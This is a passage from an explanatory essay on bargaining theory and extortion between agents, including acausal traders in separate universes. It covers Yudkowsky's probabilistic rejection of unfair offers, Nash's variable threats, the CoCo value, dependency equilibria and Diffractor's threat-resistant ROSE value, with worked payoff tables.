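| $5 | $5 | Always | 96% | $4.80 |
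| $6 | $4 | Just under 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | $3 | Just under 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | $2 | Just under 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | $1 | Just under 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject greedy demands far more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept a demand for $7 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. Soft responders accept it 90% of the time, which gives an average of $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, the proposer earns more on average by demanding $7 from everyone than by asking for $5, and the firm responders have to refuse more often to remove that advantage.

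The rule also works outside the ultimatum game. Write F for what the proposer would get from a fair deal. As before, D and R are what it gets from the deal and from a refusal. The target accepts with a probability slightly below

(F − R) / (D − R).

A target that considers (4, 10) fair would accept (4.12, 8.8) about 96% of the time, so the makers who disagreed about the two bargaining solutions would lose little from the misunderstanding.

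Others have applied the same idea to threats. The fair result for Alice is the $10,000 she has without any interaction, so Bob can pay slightly less than a third of the time without making her threat profitable. If she threatens him anyway, he averages nearly $3,000 instead of nothing. Paying occasionally also makes him more robust against imprudent threateners, who carry on whatever his policy is. Outright refusal beat paying only if they were fewer than 10% of threateners, but with occasional payment the limit rises to almost one in seven. Bob has to know Alice's payoffs to work this out, and the advice for a target that knows nothing about them is to refuse.

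In the makers' original case, the rule gives the target little protection. The target accepts a demand of *q* = 0.85 about 91% of the time and averages less than 1.5 units, compared with 10 from a fair deal. The acceptance probability depends only on what the proposer stands to gain, and the proposer gains so little from this demand that a 9% risk of refusal cancels that gain. That risk is enough to deter a proposer that cares only about its own good and predicts the target well. It would not deter one with even a mild wish to see the target lose, which commenters on the 2013 proposal called a "petty sadist". A target that expects to meet such agents should refuse more often. Yudkowsky suggested giving up on a deal altogether once the terms become too skewed.

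Another difficulty is that a proposer in a separate universe can't see the result of the target's dice roll. The 2013 version avoids this because the target can fall short by a fixed amount instead of gambling. If the target keeps slightly more than 8.5% of its effort for itself, the proposer gets just under the 10 units it would get from a fair deal, and the target gets about 1.59. But the proposer might count this shortfall as a refusal.

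### Who decides what is fair?

The rule requires a fair point, but the surplus test supplies only a baseline. Yudkowsky's 2013 version openly assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, because there is no standard way to split utilities evenly. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea for games with any number of players, but it still takes fairness as an input, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

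Yudkowsky answers that fairness works like a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because they expect others to do the same. If everyone else thinks $5 is fair, nobody gains by setting their own share higher or lower. But the same could be true if everyone thought the responder should get $7. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* noted that responders can choose their rejection rates so that the proposer's best offer is any amount less than the whole sum. For instance, a responder might always accept $9 and accept lower offers so rarely that $9 becomes the proposer's best offer.

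Some greedy schedules earn the responder less than an even split would. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that restates Yudkowsky's rule, asked why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another reader calculated that the proposer would then offer two thirds of the $10, and the responder would reject more than half of such offers. The responder would average about $3, compared with $5 from an even split.

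Yudkowsky reverses the rule for schedules without this flaw. A proposer facing a responder that takes nothing below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5 and has no reason to adopt such a policy. He makes an exception for demands that nobody designed, since it would be silly to reject a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. This reasoning assumes that both sides would think of an even split first. If they wouldn't, each can treat the other's idea of fairness as greedy, and the earlier question of who should adapt to whom returns. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the solution from more basic principles.

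Two sides who follow the rule in good faith also lose money if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves $6 of the $10. The proposer asks for $6, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should have $4, accepts at most two thirds of the time. At that rate, they average $4 and $2.67, and a third of the money is lost. Yudkowsky accepts some waste because Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can avoid it entirely without giving agents a reason to lie about what they want.

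A commenter tried to improve on the 2013 proposal by giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round game this yields 11 and 12, which is better for both players than 10 and 11. But each player's opinion then affects only the other's payoff, so a player loses nothing by being stingy and can use its opinion as a threat.

A proposer that can make a second offer could demand $9, succeed slightly less than 5/9 of the time, and ask for $5 whenever it fails, for an average of about $7.20. The responder can prevent this by making its refusals final, but it then loses deals with proposers that had an honest reason to improve their offer.

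### Is refusing an unfair offer itself a threat?

Suppose a proposer plans to keep $9 of the $10 because she wants more money, and she wishes the responder no harm. The responder tells her that if she offers less than $5, they will both get nothing. He would give up $1 to carry this out, and he would do it only to influence her. The threat is contrived by Elhauge's definition, and it meets Armstrong's condition that carrying it out must hurt the threatener. Armstrong also notes that brinkmanship and resistance to it are similar, because in both cases the parties threaten to stop the deal unless they get their conditions. One commenter called Yudkowsky's penalties for unfairness "pure blackmail". If agents should never give in to threats, it seems the proposer should ignore the responder and keep her $9.

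Under the surplus test, the responder has made no threat, because refusal leaves both players with nothing, which is what they would have had without each other. The same is true of a responder who holds out for $9. Calling only the second responder's refusal a threat requires an appeal to fairness, which some defenders of Yudkowsky's rule make. On their view, a refusal is not a threat if the proposer can still get a fair share by asking for one. This separates the two responders, but it makes the definition of a threat depend on the disputed fair point.

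In a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky replies that the rule is "not about retaliating harder" against greedier demands. The responder refuses just often enough that neither side profits from distorting its idea of what is fair.

People on the receiving end may see it differently. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a schedule its author gave a boss before a performance review, promising a 100% chance of staying after the top rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after the worst. The rating was average, the die came up 6, and the author stayed. This was received well enough in the risk analytics team the author ran, but a reader warned that it would permanently damage trust in most other workplaces.

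Deterrence is harder to excuse because it can push the other side below the baseline. If Bob is certain to use his own button after Alice uses hers, a failed threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and threatening him pays only if the chance that he gives in is above 71%. Like any retaliation of this kind, his policy contains a threat but is not extortion. The difference matters to an agent that has decided to resist pressure, because ignoring every threat would mean defying the penalties for theft too, while refusing only extortion lets it take deterrents into account.

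Baumann thinks people accept retaliation and condemn extortion mainly for practical reasons, since most agents are better off if retaliation is an accepted practice and worse off if extortion is. But that reason for condemning extortion may not apply to laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency, which are technically extortion. A pure egoist would by default walk past, and the law threatens to leave him worse off than that unless he gives up his time. Yet he may one day need help himself. Across all the emergencies he might face, as helper or victim, the law can leave him better off than he would be without it, even though he obeys it only for fear of punishment.

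## What if a trading partner threatens to produce what the other disvalues?

A maker that walks away from a deal leaves the other maker with the 1 unit it can make for itself. Suppose the proposer has a third action, which is to spend its whole effort on something the target disvalues, lowering the target's total by 20 units. If it does this after a refusal, the target ends with 1 − 20 = −19. The proposer ends with 0, because nobody has made any of its good. The example assumes that the proposer gains nothing from the harm, since an agent that valued the harm for its own sake would do it anyway.

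### Two uses of the same threat

The proposer can use this threat to demand that the target work for nothing, or to demand a real trade on terms that are poor for the target, with the proposer keeping 85% of its own effort.

| Demand | No interaction | Deal | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for nothing | (1, 1) | (11, 0) | (0, −19) |
| Accept a poor split | (1, 1) | (10.85, 1.5) | (0, −19) |

*Payoffs in the order proposer, target.*

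No target would work for nothing without the threat, but a threatened target that considers only this encounter gives in if it thinks the chance of harm is above 1 in 20.

The poor split is different because 1.5 units is more than the target would have alone, so the threat matters only to a target that would otherwise hold out for more. Suppose some proposers would agree to the equal exchange if the target held out. If the rest just don't trade, holding out is the better choice when more than 5.6% of proposers would agree. If the rest harm the target instead, it is the better choice only when more than 71% would agree.

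The proposer gains little from either demand if the target would have agreed to the equal exchange. That exchange gives the proposer 10 units, so the threat adds at most 1 unit and risks all 10. The proposer does better on average only if the target gives in more than nine times in ten. A proposer with no honest trade to offer risks only the 1 unit it could make for itself, so it does better on average by demanding work for nothing if the target gives in more than one time in eleven.

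### Which comparison should decide?

The surplus test compares the outcome of the deal, and the outcome of refusing it, with what would happen if the parties never interacted. The demand to work for nothing fails both comparisons and is plain extortion. The poor split passes the first comparison but fails the second.

One could judge a proposal by whether accepting it leaves the target better off than if the proposer did not exist. Even the poor split meets this standard. A target that instead rejects every proposal backed by a threat will sometimes reject a good trade, including the equal exchange if the proposer had attached a threat to it.

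But the threat itself rarely helps the target. If the target would have taken 1.5 units anyway, the threat changes nothing. If it would have held out and received 10, the threat leaves it 8.5 units worse off. The threat helps only a target that would have held out in vain, and that target gains half a unit. A target that accepts 1.5 units instead of 10 when threatened also gives proposers a reason to make threats.

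The target can use both comparisons, starting with refusal. If refusing would leave it below the baseline, the target disregards the threat and judges the deal as if refusing would leave it with 1 unit. Treutlein takes a similar view of bargaining in general: if an opponent commits to a threat, one should not measure the gains from trade relative to the outcome of that threat. A target that does this refuses to work for nothing and accepts the equal exchange, whether or not a threat comes with it. Accepting the equal exchange doesn't reward the threat, because the proposer gets the same 10 units it would have got without one. The target treats the poor split like any other lopsided offer.

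Refusing some demands can leave the target worse off if the proposer isn't deterred. Suppose the target follows Yudkowsky's rule and refuses the poor split just often enough to make demanding it unprofitable, which means accepting about 92% of the time. If the proposer makes the demand anyway and does the harm after each refusal, the target averages about −0.1 units. If the proposer only walked away after a refusal, the target would average nearly 1.5.

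Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it changes what most proposers do. When the demand is to work for nothing, the earlier condition on imprudent threateners implies that refusing is the better policy if fewer than 5% of proposers threaten a known refuser anyway and the rest leave it alone. If the rest offer it the equal exchange instead, the limit rises to 34%.

### Nash's variable threats

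Game theorists have an older account of such threats, in which they simply add to a player's bargaining power. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. His original theory took the disagreement point as given. In the extended theory, the players create it themselves:

1. Each player commits to a threat, which is a strategy it will carry out if they fail to agree.
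2. The payoffs from playing the two threats against each other become the disagreement point, and the players settle on the Nash bargaining solution measured from there.

A player who looks ahead to the bargain chooses the threat that leads to the best terms, even if carrying it out would hurt that player. The threat point is the disagreement point reached when neither player can get better terms by changing its own threat. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) note that the game of choosing threats has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs.

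Harsanyi and Selten later distinguished bargaining with variable threats, where each side can choose how to retaliate and commit to it, from bargaining with fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without an agreement. The surplus test in effect treats every encounter as having fixed threats, and assumes that if the two sides don't agree, each gets the outcome it would have had without interacting.

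In the makers' original example, the two approaches give the same result. Each maker does best for itself by making its own good, which also leaves the other with as little as possible, so the threat point is (1, 1). The harmful action gives the proposer another possible threat, which would move the disagreement point to (0, −19).

Surprisingly, this doesn't change the bargain. Measured from (0, −19), the Nash bargaining solution is still the equal exchange. If the proposer keeps a fraction *q* of its effort, the product of the gains is

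(10 + *q*)(29 − 10*q*),

which is largest at *q* = 0. Beyond the equal exchange, the target loses 10 units for every unit the proposer gains, and the threat isn't severe enough to justify such an inefficient transfer. The harm would have to exceed 91 units before the solution gave the proposer anything extra. The proposer can still get 10.85 or 11 units by making a take-it-or-leave-it demand, but the target need not concede that much if both sides bargain by Nash's rule.

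Nash's theory also requires that players can bind themselves to their threats, because after a refusal the proposer would rather make 1 unit of its own good than do the harm and have nothing. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the theory a firmer foundation and extends it to repeated games with contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem in those games, but a single encounter between separate universes lacks their repetition.

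### The CoCo value

Threats are worth more when the parties can pay each other, because money can move between them without waste. Kalai and Kalai show that with such side payments, the theories of Nash, Raiffa and Selten all lead to the same division. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

The idea is to split a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' payoffs from a combination of actions, then

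CoCo value of player 1 = max (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 + minmax (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2,

CoCo value of player 2 = max (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − minmax (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2.

The first term is half the largest total the players can produce together. The second is the largest half-difference player 1 can guarantee while player 2 tries to minimize it.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place.

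| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

*Daily profits in dollars, in the order vendor 1, vendor 2.*

The largest total is $680, and half of that is $340. In the competitive part, both vendors go to the beach, where half the difference between their earnings is $100. The CoCo value is therefore (440, 240). Vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to go to the airport. Neither has made a threat, because both would go to the beach anyway if they ignored each other. Under the deal, each makes $140 more than if both went to the beach.

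The same formula rewards a player for being able to do harm. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, gives the simplest case in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Suppose one player gains an option it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The largest total stays the same, because using the option would only destroy value. But half the difference between the players rises by $500, so the player with the option can demand $500 for not using it. The formula counts the $1,000 of avoided harm as a gain from cooperation and gives each player half.

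In simple cases like this, a player that can do harm worth *h* at a cost of *c* to itself gains (*h* − *c*)/2 if *h* is greater than *c*. Alice can destroy $10,000 of Bob's money for $500, so under the CoCo value Bob should pay her $4,750, more than the $1,000 she asked for.

A threat is worth nothing if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, compare two games in which both players can receive a payoff of 2, but player 1 can reduce player 2's payoff to 0. If player 1 loses nothing by doing this, the CoCo value is (3, 1). If player 1 loses more than 2, the value is (2, 2). They argue that a solution should reflect how credible a threat is, and that one based only on what each player can secure alone does not.

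The makers can't pay each other, but suppose they valued a common currency and could. The CoCo value would be (10, 10) without the harmful action and (19.5, 0.5) with it, which leaves the target with less than the 1 unit it would have had alone. If the proposer found a way to do 40 units of harm instead of 20, the target's value would fall to −9.5. Diffractor objects that the rule encourages everyone to invent ever nastier ways of hurting others, purely to improve their bargaining position. If both makers could do the same harm, the value would return to (10, 10), and neither would gain from the ability.

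### Can an extra option count against its owner?

The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. One of them is that gaining an action never makes a player worse off, and Nash's axioms include a version of it. This holds even when the new action is a way to harm the other player.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. Otherwise neither gains anything. Under the CoCo value each gets 3, because the one who doesn't water pays the other 2. If a neighbour with a broken sprinkler instead kept the full 5 while the other watered and got only 1, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The axiom removes that incentive, and each still gets 3 when one sprinkler is broken.

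But the neighbour with the working sprinkler would water the lawn for her own sake. She gets 3 instead of 1 only because she could leave it dry, which would cost her 1 and the other neighbour 5. By the surplus test, that is a threat, because his payment of 2 leaves him worse off than if they had never interacted. Kalai and Kalai concede that the result may seem unfair if she owns the lawn and he only likes to look at it.

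They also point out that both neighbours can try to commit first. He could cut off communication and wait for her to water. She could irrevocably tell her gardener to water only if he pays $4, then walk away. He would then get 1 and she would get 5. They see the CoCo value as a way to balance such competing commitments.

Diffractor rejects the axiom because of the game of Chicken. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If the driver gains a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that he swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes him worse off. Diffractor would concede a great deal to someone whom chance had locked into doing harm, but sees no reason to concede anything to someone who could do something else.

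A commenter replied that a driver who can choose any policy can also choose to drive straight if bargaining fails. An opponent's threat to do so is then a real possibility, so a rule that accounts for it doesn't rely on an absurd hypothetical.

### A bargain that is worse than no bargain

Agents in separate universes have no common currency to pay each other in, so the CoCo value doesn't apply to them directly. Nash's theory doesn't need side payments. Treutlein gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has an additional, harmful action and a threat changes the theory's result.

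| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Player 1 defects | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

*Payoffs in the order player 1, player 2.*

Each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with payoffs of (3, 3). With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which gives (4, 4).

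Player 2 can get better terms by threatening harm. If player 1 defects, player 2 loses only 1 unit by doing harm instead of defecting, while player 1 loses 6. Player 1's best reply is still to defect, because cooperating would lower its disagreement payoff further and lead to worse terms. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2).

The best deals for player 2 lie on the line between (4, 4) and (2, 5), where player 1 gives up 2 units for each unit that player 2 gains. On this line, player 2's payoff is 6 − *u*₁/2, so the product of the gains over the threat point is

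(*u*₁ + 3)(4 − *u*₁/2).

This is largest at *u*₁ = 2.5, so the solution is (2.5, 4.75). The players can reach it if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects three quarters of the time. Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), which is each player's gain over the threat point.

| Measured from | Disagreement point | Bargain | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | 1 | 1 |
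| Threat point | (−3, 2) | (2.5, 4.75) | 5.5 | 2.75 |

The second bargain leaves player 1 half a unit worse off than if the two had ignored each other, so with the Nash equilibrium as the baseline, it counts as extortion under the surplus test. Measured from the threat point, the same bargain looks like a trade that favors player 1, who gains twice as much as player 2.

### Beliefs that support extortion

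Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to examine whether the reasoning behind acausal trade rules out such a bargain. In this equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each player treats its own action as evidence about what the others do.

More exactly, a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability gives that player at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative. Each expected payoff is conditional on the player taking the action being evaluated. Because conditional probabilities are undefined for actions with zero probability, the definition treats the distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every action has positive probability.

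The equal exchange is a dependency equilibrium for the two makers. Suppose they almost certainly both cooperate, but with a tiny probability both work for themselves. A maker that cooperates then expects 10 units, and one that works for itself expects 1. These expectations stay the same as the probability shrinks to zero.

Treutlein proves that an agreed outcome is a dependency equilibrium if each player has a fallback strategy and no player could do better than the agreed outcome by making the best reply to the others' fallbacks. The supporting beliefs are that everyone almost certainly does their part, and that a player who departs from the agreed outcome should expect the others to use their fallbacks.

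To apply this to threats, let the fallback strategies be the threats. If a player could do better than its bargained payoff by replying differently to the others' threats, that reply would have been a better threat, because the Nash bargaining solution never gives a player less than its disagreement payoff. But at the threat point no player has a better threat, so no such reply exists. The bargain measured from the threat point is therefore always a dependency equilibrium.

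In the example, player 1 believes that player 2 will do harm if player 1 departs from the bargain. Player 1 would then get at most −3, so it accepts 2.5. Player 2 believes that player 1 will defect if player 2 departs, in which case player 2 would get at most 3 instead of 4.75.

The same reasoning applies to the makers. A target that believes refusal goes together with harm prefers working for nothing, which gives it 0, to refusing, which gives it −19. Even working for nothing can therefore be part of a dependency equilibrium. Without the harmful action, no beliefs could support that outcome, because the target can always secure 1 unit by working for itself. Extortion is consistent with acausal reasoning because the proposer can push the target below the baseline.

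Consistency is a weak requirement, though. Every outcome at least as good for all players as a Nash equilibrium, including mutual cooperation at (4, 4), is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein says only that the result gives some basic plausibility to beliefs that lead to the threat-based bargain. The result does not show that anyone has reason to hold those beliefs. If the players' actions are independent, only the Nash equilibrium remains.

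### Do threats matter less in ECL?

Treutlein thinks threats are plausibly even less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining, but is unsure how the reasons for discounting them carry over.

One reason to think threats don't matter in ECL is that it involves no explicit threats, so nobody is coerced into joining. This can't settle the matter, because acausal threats are never explicit. Treutlein also allows that threats might matter for the same reason bargaining does. Participants in ECL don't bargain either, but they may all choose a bargaining solution because it is the natural one to expect others to choose. If they thought the natural solution started from the threat point, threats would affect the outcome even though nobody made any.

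A second reason is that humans often can't credibly commit to hurting themselves in order to hurt someone else. This may well be true, but the distant agents in ECL might not have the same limitation.

The third reason is that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. This is the incentive argument again, with the same limits. If player 1 refuses, it gets 3 against opponents who then leave it alone and −3 against those who do the harm anyway. Refusing beats accepting, which yields 2.5, only if fewer than one in twelve opponents would do the harm anyway.

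A better reason is that a threat is a conditional policy, so someone has to detect or predict the refusal before carrying it out. Traders who simulate each other can do this, but participants in ECL are supposed to have only the similarity of their reasoning to go on. For the threat-based bargain to hold, player 1 must regard its own refusal as evidence that player 2 will do harm. But if player 1 decides to look after its own interests, similar agents probably do the same, which means that player 2 defects rather than does harm. Player 1 would then get 3 by refusing, and has no reason to accept 2.5.

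Similarity also gives the stronger side a reason not to threaten. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that an agent that gives up opportunities to exploit others makes it more likely that similar agents with different values do the same. Suppose a maker is equally likely to be able to do the harm or to be exposed to it. If everyone in the stronger position successfully demands work for nothing, the maker averages 5.5 units across the two roles, compared with 10 under the equal exchange. Even a successful threat is wasteful here, unlike in the button case.

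This reasoning applies even when the weaker party can't strike back. Oesterheld holds that participants should benefit even those who can't benefit them in return, because deciding to do so is also evidence about how agents who can will act. By the same logic, an agent that could safely threaten a helpless target has reason not to do so if other agents could threaten it. An agent lacks this reason if it is confident that nobody can harm it, or if it sees no connection between its own choice to threaten and other agents' choices.

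## Can a bargaining rule give threats no weight?

Under Nash's theory and the CoCo value, a player can get better terms by being able to do harm. In 2022, Diffractor looked for a rule that would not reward this ability.

### How the CoCo value lets threats in

The axiom that Diffractor rejects, by which gaining an action never makes a player worse off, is what lets threats into the CoCo value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* sketches how the proof uses it. Applied to Alice's button, the CoCo value gives her $14,750 and Bob $5,250, and the proof runs as follows:

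1. Suppose Alice can do nothing except press her button, which leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Bob has a special button that gives each of them their CoCo value instead. He would be foolish not to use it, so Alice gets $14,750.
2. Give Alice the option of leaving her button alone. By the axiom, she still gets at least $14,750.
3. Take away Bob's special button. He and Alice can reach the same result without it, and a second axiom says that redundant actions make no difference.
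4. The same argument from Bob's side gives him at least $5,250. They have only $20,000 between them, so each gets exactly the CoCo value.

Diffractor's objection applies to the second step, where Bob has to pay as much to someone who could leave him alone as to someone who could not.

### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

Under the CoCo value, Alice's fallback is to press the button, but only because she expects Bob to pay. If talks sometimes failed, she would wish she had picked a different fallback.

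Diffractor therefore suggested that each player's fallback should be its best response to the other's. The players would fall back on a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. The players would then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the fallback equally.

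This rule gives Alice nothing for her button, because her best response is to leave it alone. If the makers had a common currency, each would get 10 units, whether or not one could harm the other.

One problem is that a game can have many correlated equilibria. In the example of the two neighbours who share a lawn, whoever waters it gains 1 and the other gains 5. If both sprinklers work, either neighbour watering while the other does nothing is an equilibrium, and so is any lottery between these two outcomes. These fallbacks already produce the largest possible total, so there is no surplus left to split. The rule then permits every division from (1, 5) to (5, 1).

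The other problem arises with more than two players. Dividing the gains requires knowing what each group could achieve without the rest, which depends on whether the others unite against it, form groups of their own or act alone. Diffractor found no principled way to choose among these assumptions.

The commenter who defended the harmful fallback in Chicken also objected to the reasoning behind this rule. The rule excludes a harmful fallback because the player would regret it once talks had failed, but refusing threats also means keeping to a policy that looks bad after the fact. The commenter suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. Nobody can observe this if bargaining never breaks down, so one might have to assume that it sometimes does.

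### Paying for what the other gives up

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, one player acts and the other can only pay. The payer asks the actor to do whatever produces the largest total, and pays just enough to leave the actor as well off as its own favourite action would. If *u*₁ is the actor's payoff from an action and *u*₂ is the payer's, then

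ROSE value of the actor = max *u*₁,

ROSE value of the payer = max (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max *u*₁.

Strictly speaking, the payer adds a cent to break the tie. The table compares this rule with the other two, using Alice's button and the two noisy neighbours as examples.

| Rule | Bob pays Alice not to press | Listener pays the neighbour who likes loud music | Listener pays the neighbour who plays it for money |
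|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $4,750 | $18 | $14 |
| Equilibrium fallback, equal split | $0 | $18 | $0 |
| ROSE value | $0 | $6 | $0 |

The second and third rules both distinguish the trade from the threats, but they set different prices for the trade. The ROSE price is $6, the value of the enjoyment the neighbour gives up. Nozick set the same limit for the author who abandons a real plan to publish.

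Diffractor rejects the equal split because a tiny change in someone's tastes can greatly affect the price. Suppose a neighbour values playing loud music at one cent. He would play it if left alone, so an equal split of the gain from silence gives him about $15. If he would instead pay one cent to avoid the music, he would keep quiet and get nothing. An equal split therefore lets him earn about $15 by acquiring a slight taste for loud music, whereas the ROSE value would give him one cent.

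Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only rule for this simple case that meets five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what it can secure alone.
- Duplicate actions make no difference.
- The players do not settle for a wasteful outcome.
- The actor never loses by gaining an action.
- Costless buttons that destroy utility make no difference.

The fourth condition keeps the axiom behind the CoCo value, but only for the actor. The proof starts from an artificial game and changes it into the real one:

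1. Suppose the actor has a button that gives both players their ROSE values, and otherwise only actions that give the payer at least that much. The actor can secure its ROSE value by pressing the button, and the payer is safe whatever the actor does. Together, their ROSE values make up the largest total, so neither can get more.
2. Give the actor buttons that destroy either player's utility. By the fifth condition, the result stays the same.
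3. Add the actor's remaining real actions. The actor could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the ROSE button and destroying some utility, so these actions are redundant.
4. Remove the ROSE button and the destructive buttons. The actor cannot gain from losing them, but it cannot lose either, because its favourite real action still secures the same amount. Since nothing goes to waste, the payer's share also stays the same.

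### Taking turns to go first

If both players can act, each might try to influence the other. Suppose one moves first and the other replies. The second player can adopt a policy of rewarding the moves it likes. The first can then adopt a policy for responding to such policies, and so on without end. Diffractor observes that at the higher levels of this regress, both players converge on a policy of hurting the other as much as possible unless the other gives in.

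The ROSE value stops this regress at the bottom. One player commits to an action, and the other does whatever is then best for itself unless someone pays it to do otherwise. Diffractor calls this an initiative game:

1. The first player commits to an action, or to a lottery over actions.
2. It pays the second player just enough to give the reply with the largest total instead of its own favourite reply. It chooses the commitment that leaves it with the most after this payment.
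3. The second player offers the first the same amount to join in the best outcome overall, and keeps the rest.

Write *S*₁ for what player 1 can claim by going first, *S*₂ for what player 2 can claim by going first, and *M* for the largest total they can produce. A player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets from going first and from going second:

ROSE value of player 1 = *M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2,

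ROSE value of player 2 = *M*/2 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

For a worked case, return to the makers with a common currency, one of whom can lower the other's total by 20 units. If the proposer goes first, it has three possible commitments:

| Proposer commits to | Largest total after the target's reply | Target's best payoff without payment | Left for the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making its own good | 11 | 1 | 10 |
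| Making the target's good | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Doing harm | −10 | −19 | 9 |

The proposer commits to making its own good and can claim 10 units. The target then offers the full exchange, which produces 20 units, and keeps the other 10. If the target goes first, each again gets 10. The ROSE value is therefore (10, 10), compared with (19.5, 0.5) under the CoCo value.

Harming the target lowers the target's best payoff by 20 units, so the target would settle for 20 less. But it also reduces the total the proposer can claim from by 20, so the proposer gains nothing and loses the unit it could have made for itself.

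The two rules can also disagree when nobody threatens anyone. If the first hot-dog vendor goes first, it commits to the beach. The second would earn $100 by following it there and $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport. This leaves the first vendor with $580 and the second with $100. If the second vendor goes first, it commits to the beach and pays the first $60 to go to the airport. The second can then claim $140 of the best total, and the first gets the remaining $540. Averaging the two orders gives (560, 120), while the CoCo value is (440, 240).

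Diffractor also derives the ROSE value from Yudkowsky's way of handling disagreements about fairness. Suppose each vendor thinks the fair result is the one in which it goes first. The first vendor won't let the second have more than $100, and the second won't let the first have more than $540. They would waste $40 of the $680 they could earn, so they split that $40 equally and reach (560, 120) again.

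### The theorem about destructive buttons

Diffractor proves that the same holds for every game. Suppose each player gains buttons that destroy any player's utility up to some limit, without reducing the utility of whoever presses them. Every ROSE value stays the same, even if one player's button is powerful and another's is useless. ROSE values also change only slightly when payoffs change slightly, so someone who mildly enjoys pressing a button gets only a small concession for leaving it alone.

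Diffractor first tried to extend the rule to more than two players by averaging what each player would add to every group it could join, a standard way to divide gains. This failed in an example where one of the players is a bomb in a shared house. The bomb loses $1 if it does not explode, and an explosion leaves everyone with nothing. Nearly every group is $1 worse off with the bomb, because the group has to compensate it, so the method gives the bomb almost −$1. The bomb can secure zero by exploding, so it explodes. Diffractor fixed this by putting all the players in a random order and letting each one extract surplus from those after it, which gives everyone at least what they could secure alone.

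Giving up the axiom has the drawback that Kalai and Kalai warned about. If both neighbours' sprinklers work, each neighbour has a ROSE value of 3. If one sprinkler breaks, its owner can only pay, and the other neighbour would water the lawn anyway. The owner's value then rises to 5, so the owner has a reason to break the sprinkler deliberately.

### Threats that depend on the answer

The buttons in the theorem do the same damage whatever the target does, but Alice will press hers only if Bob refuses to pay. Suppose she can either leave him alone or press unless he hands over $1,000, and he can either pay or refuse.

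If Alice goes first, she commits to the threat, and Bob's best reply is to pay, which leaves her with $11,000 and him with $9,000. If Bob goes first, he commits to keeping his money, and Alice leaves him alone. The ROSE value is the average of these two outcomes, ($10,500, $9,500), so under this rule Bob pays her $500. If she demanded everything he owns, he would pay $5,000, which is more than he would pay under the CoCo value. Either payment leaves him worse off than if they had never interacted, so the rule still rewards extortion.

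Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats can raise the threatener's value, but stresses that the increase depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much damage it can do. In the makers' case, a policy of doing harm unless the target works for nothing raises the proposer's value from 10 to 10.5, whether the harm is 20 units or 2,000. If both makers adopt such policies, their values return to (10, 10).

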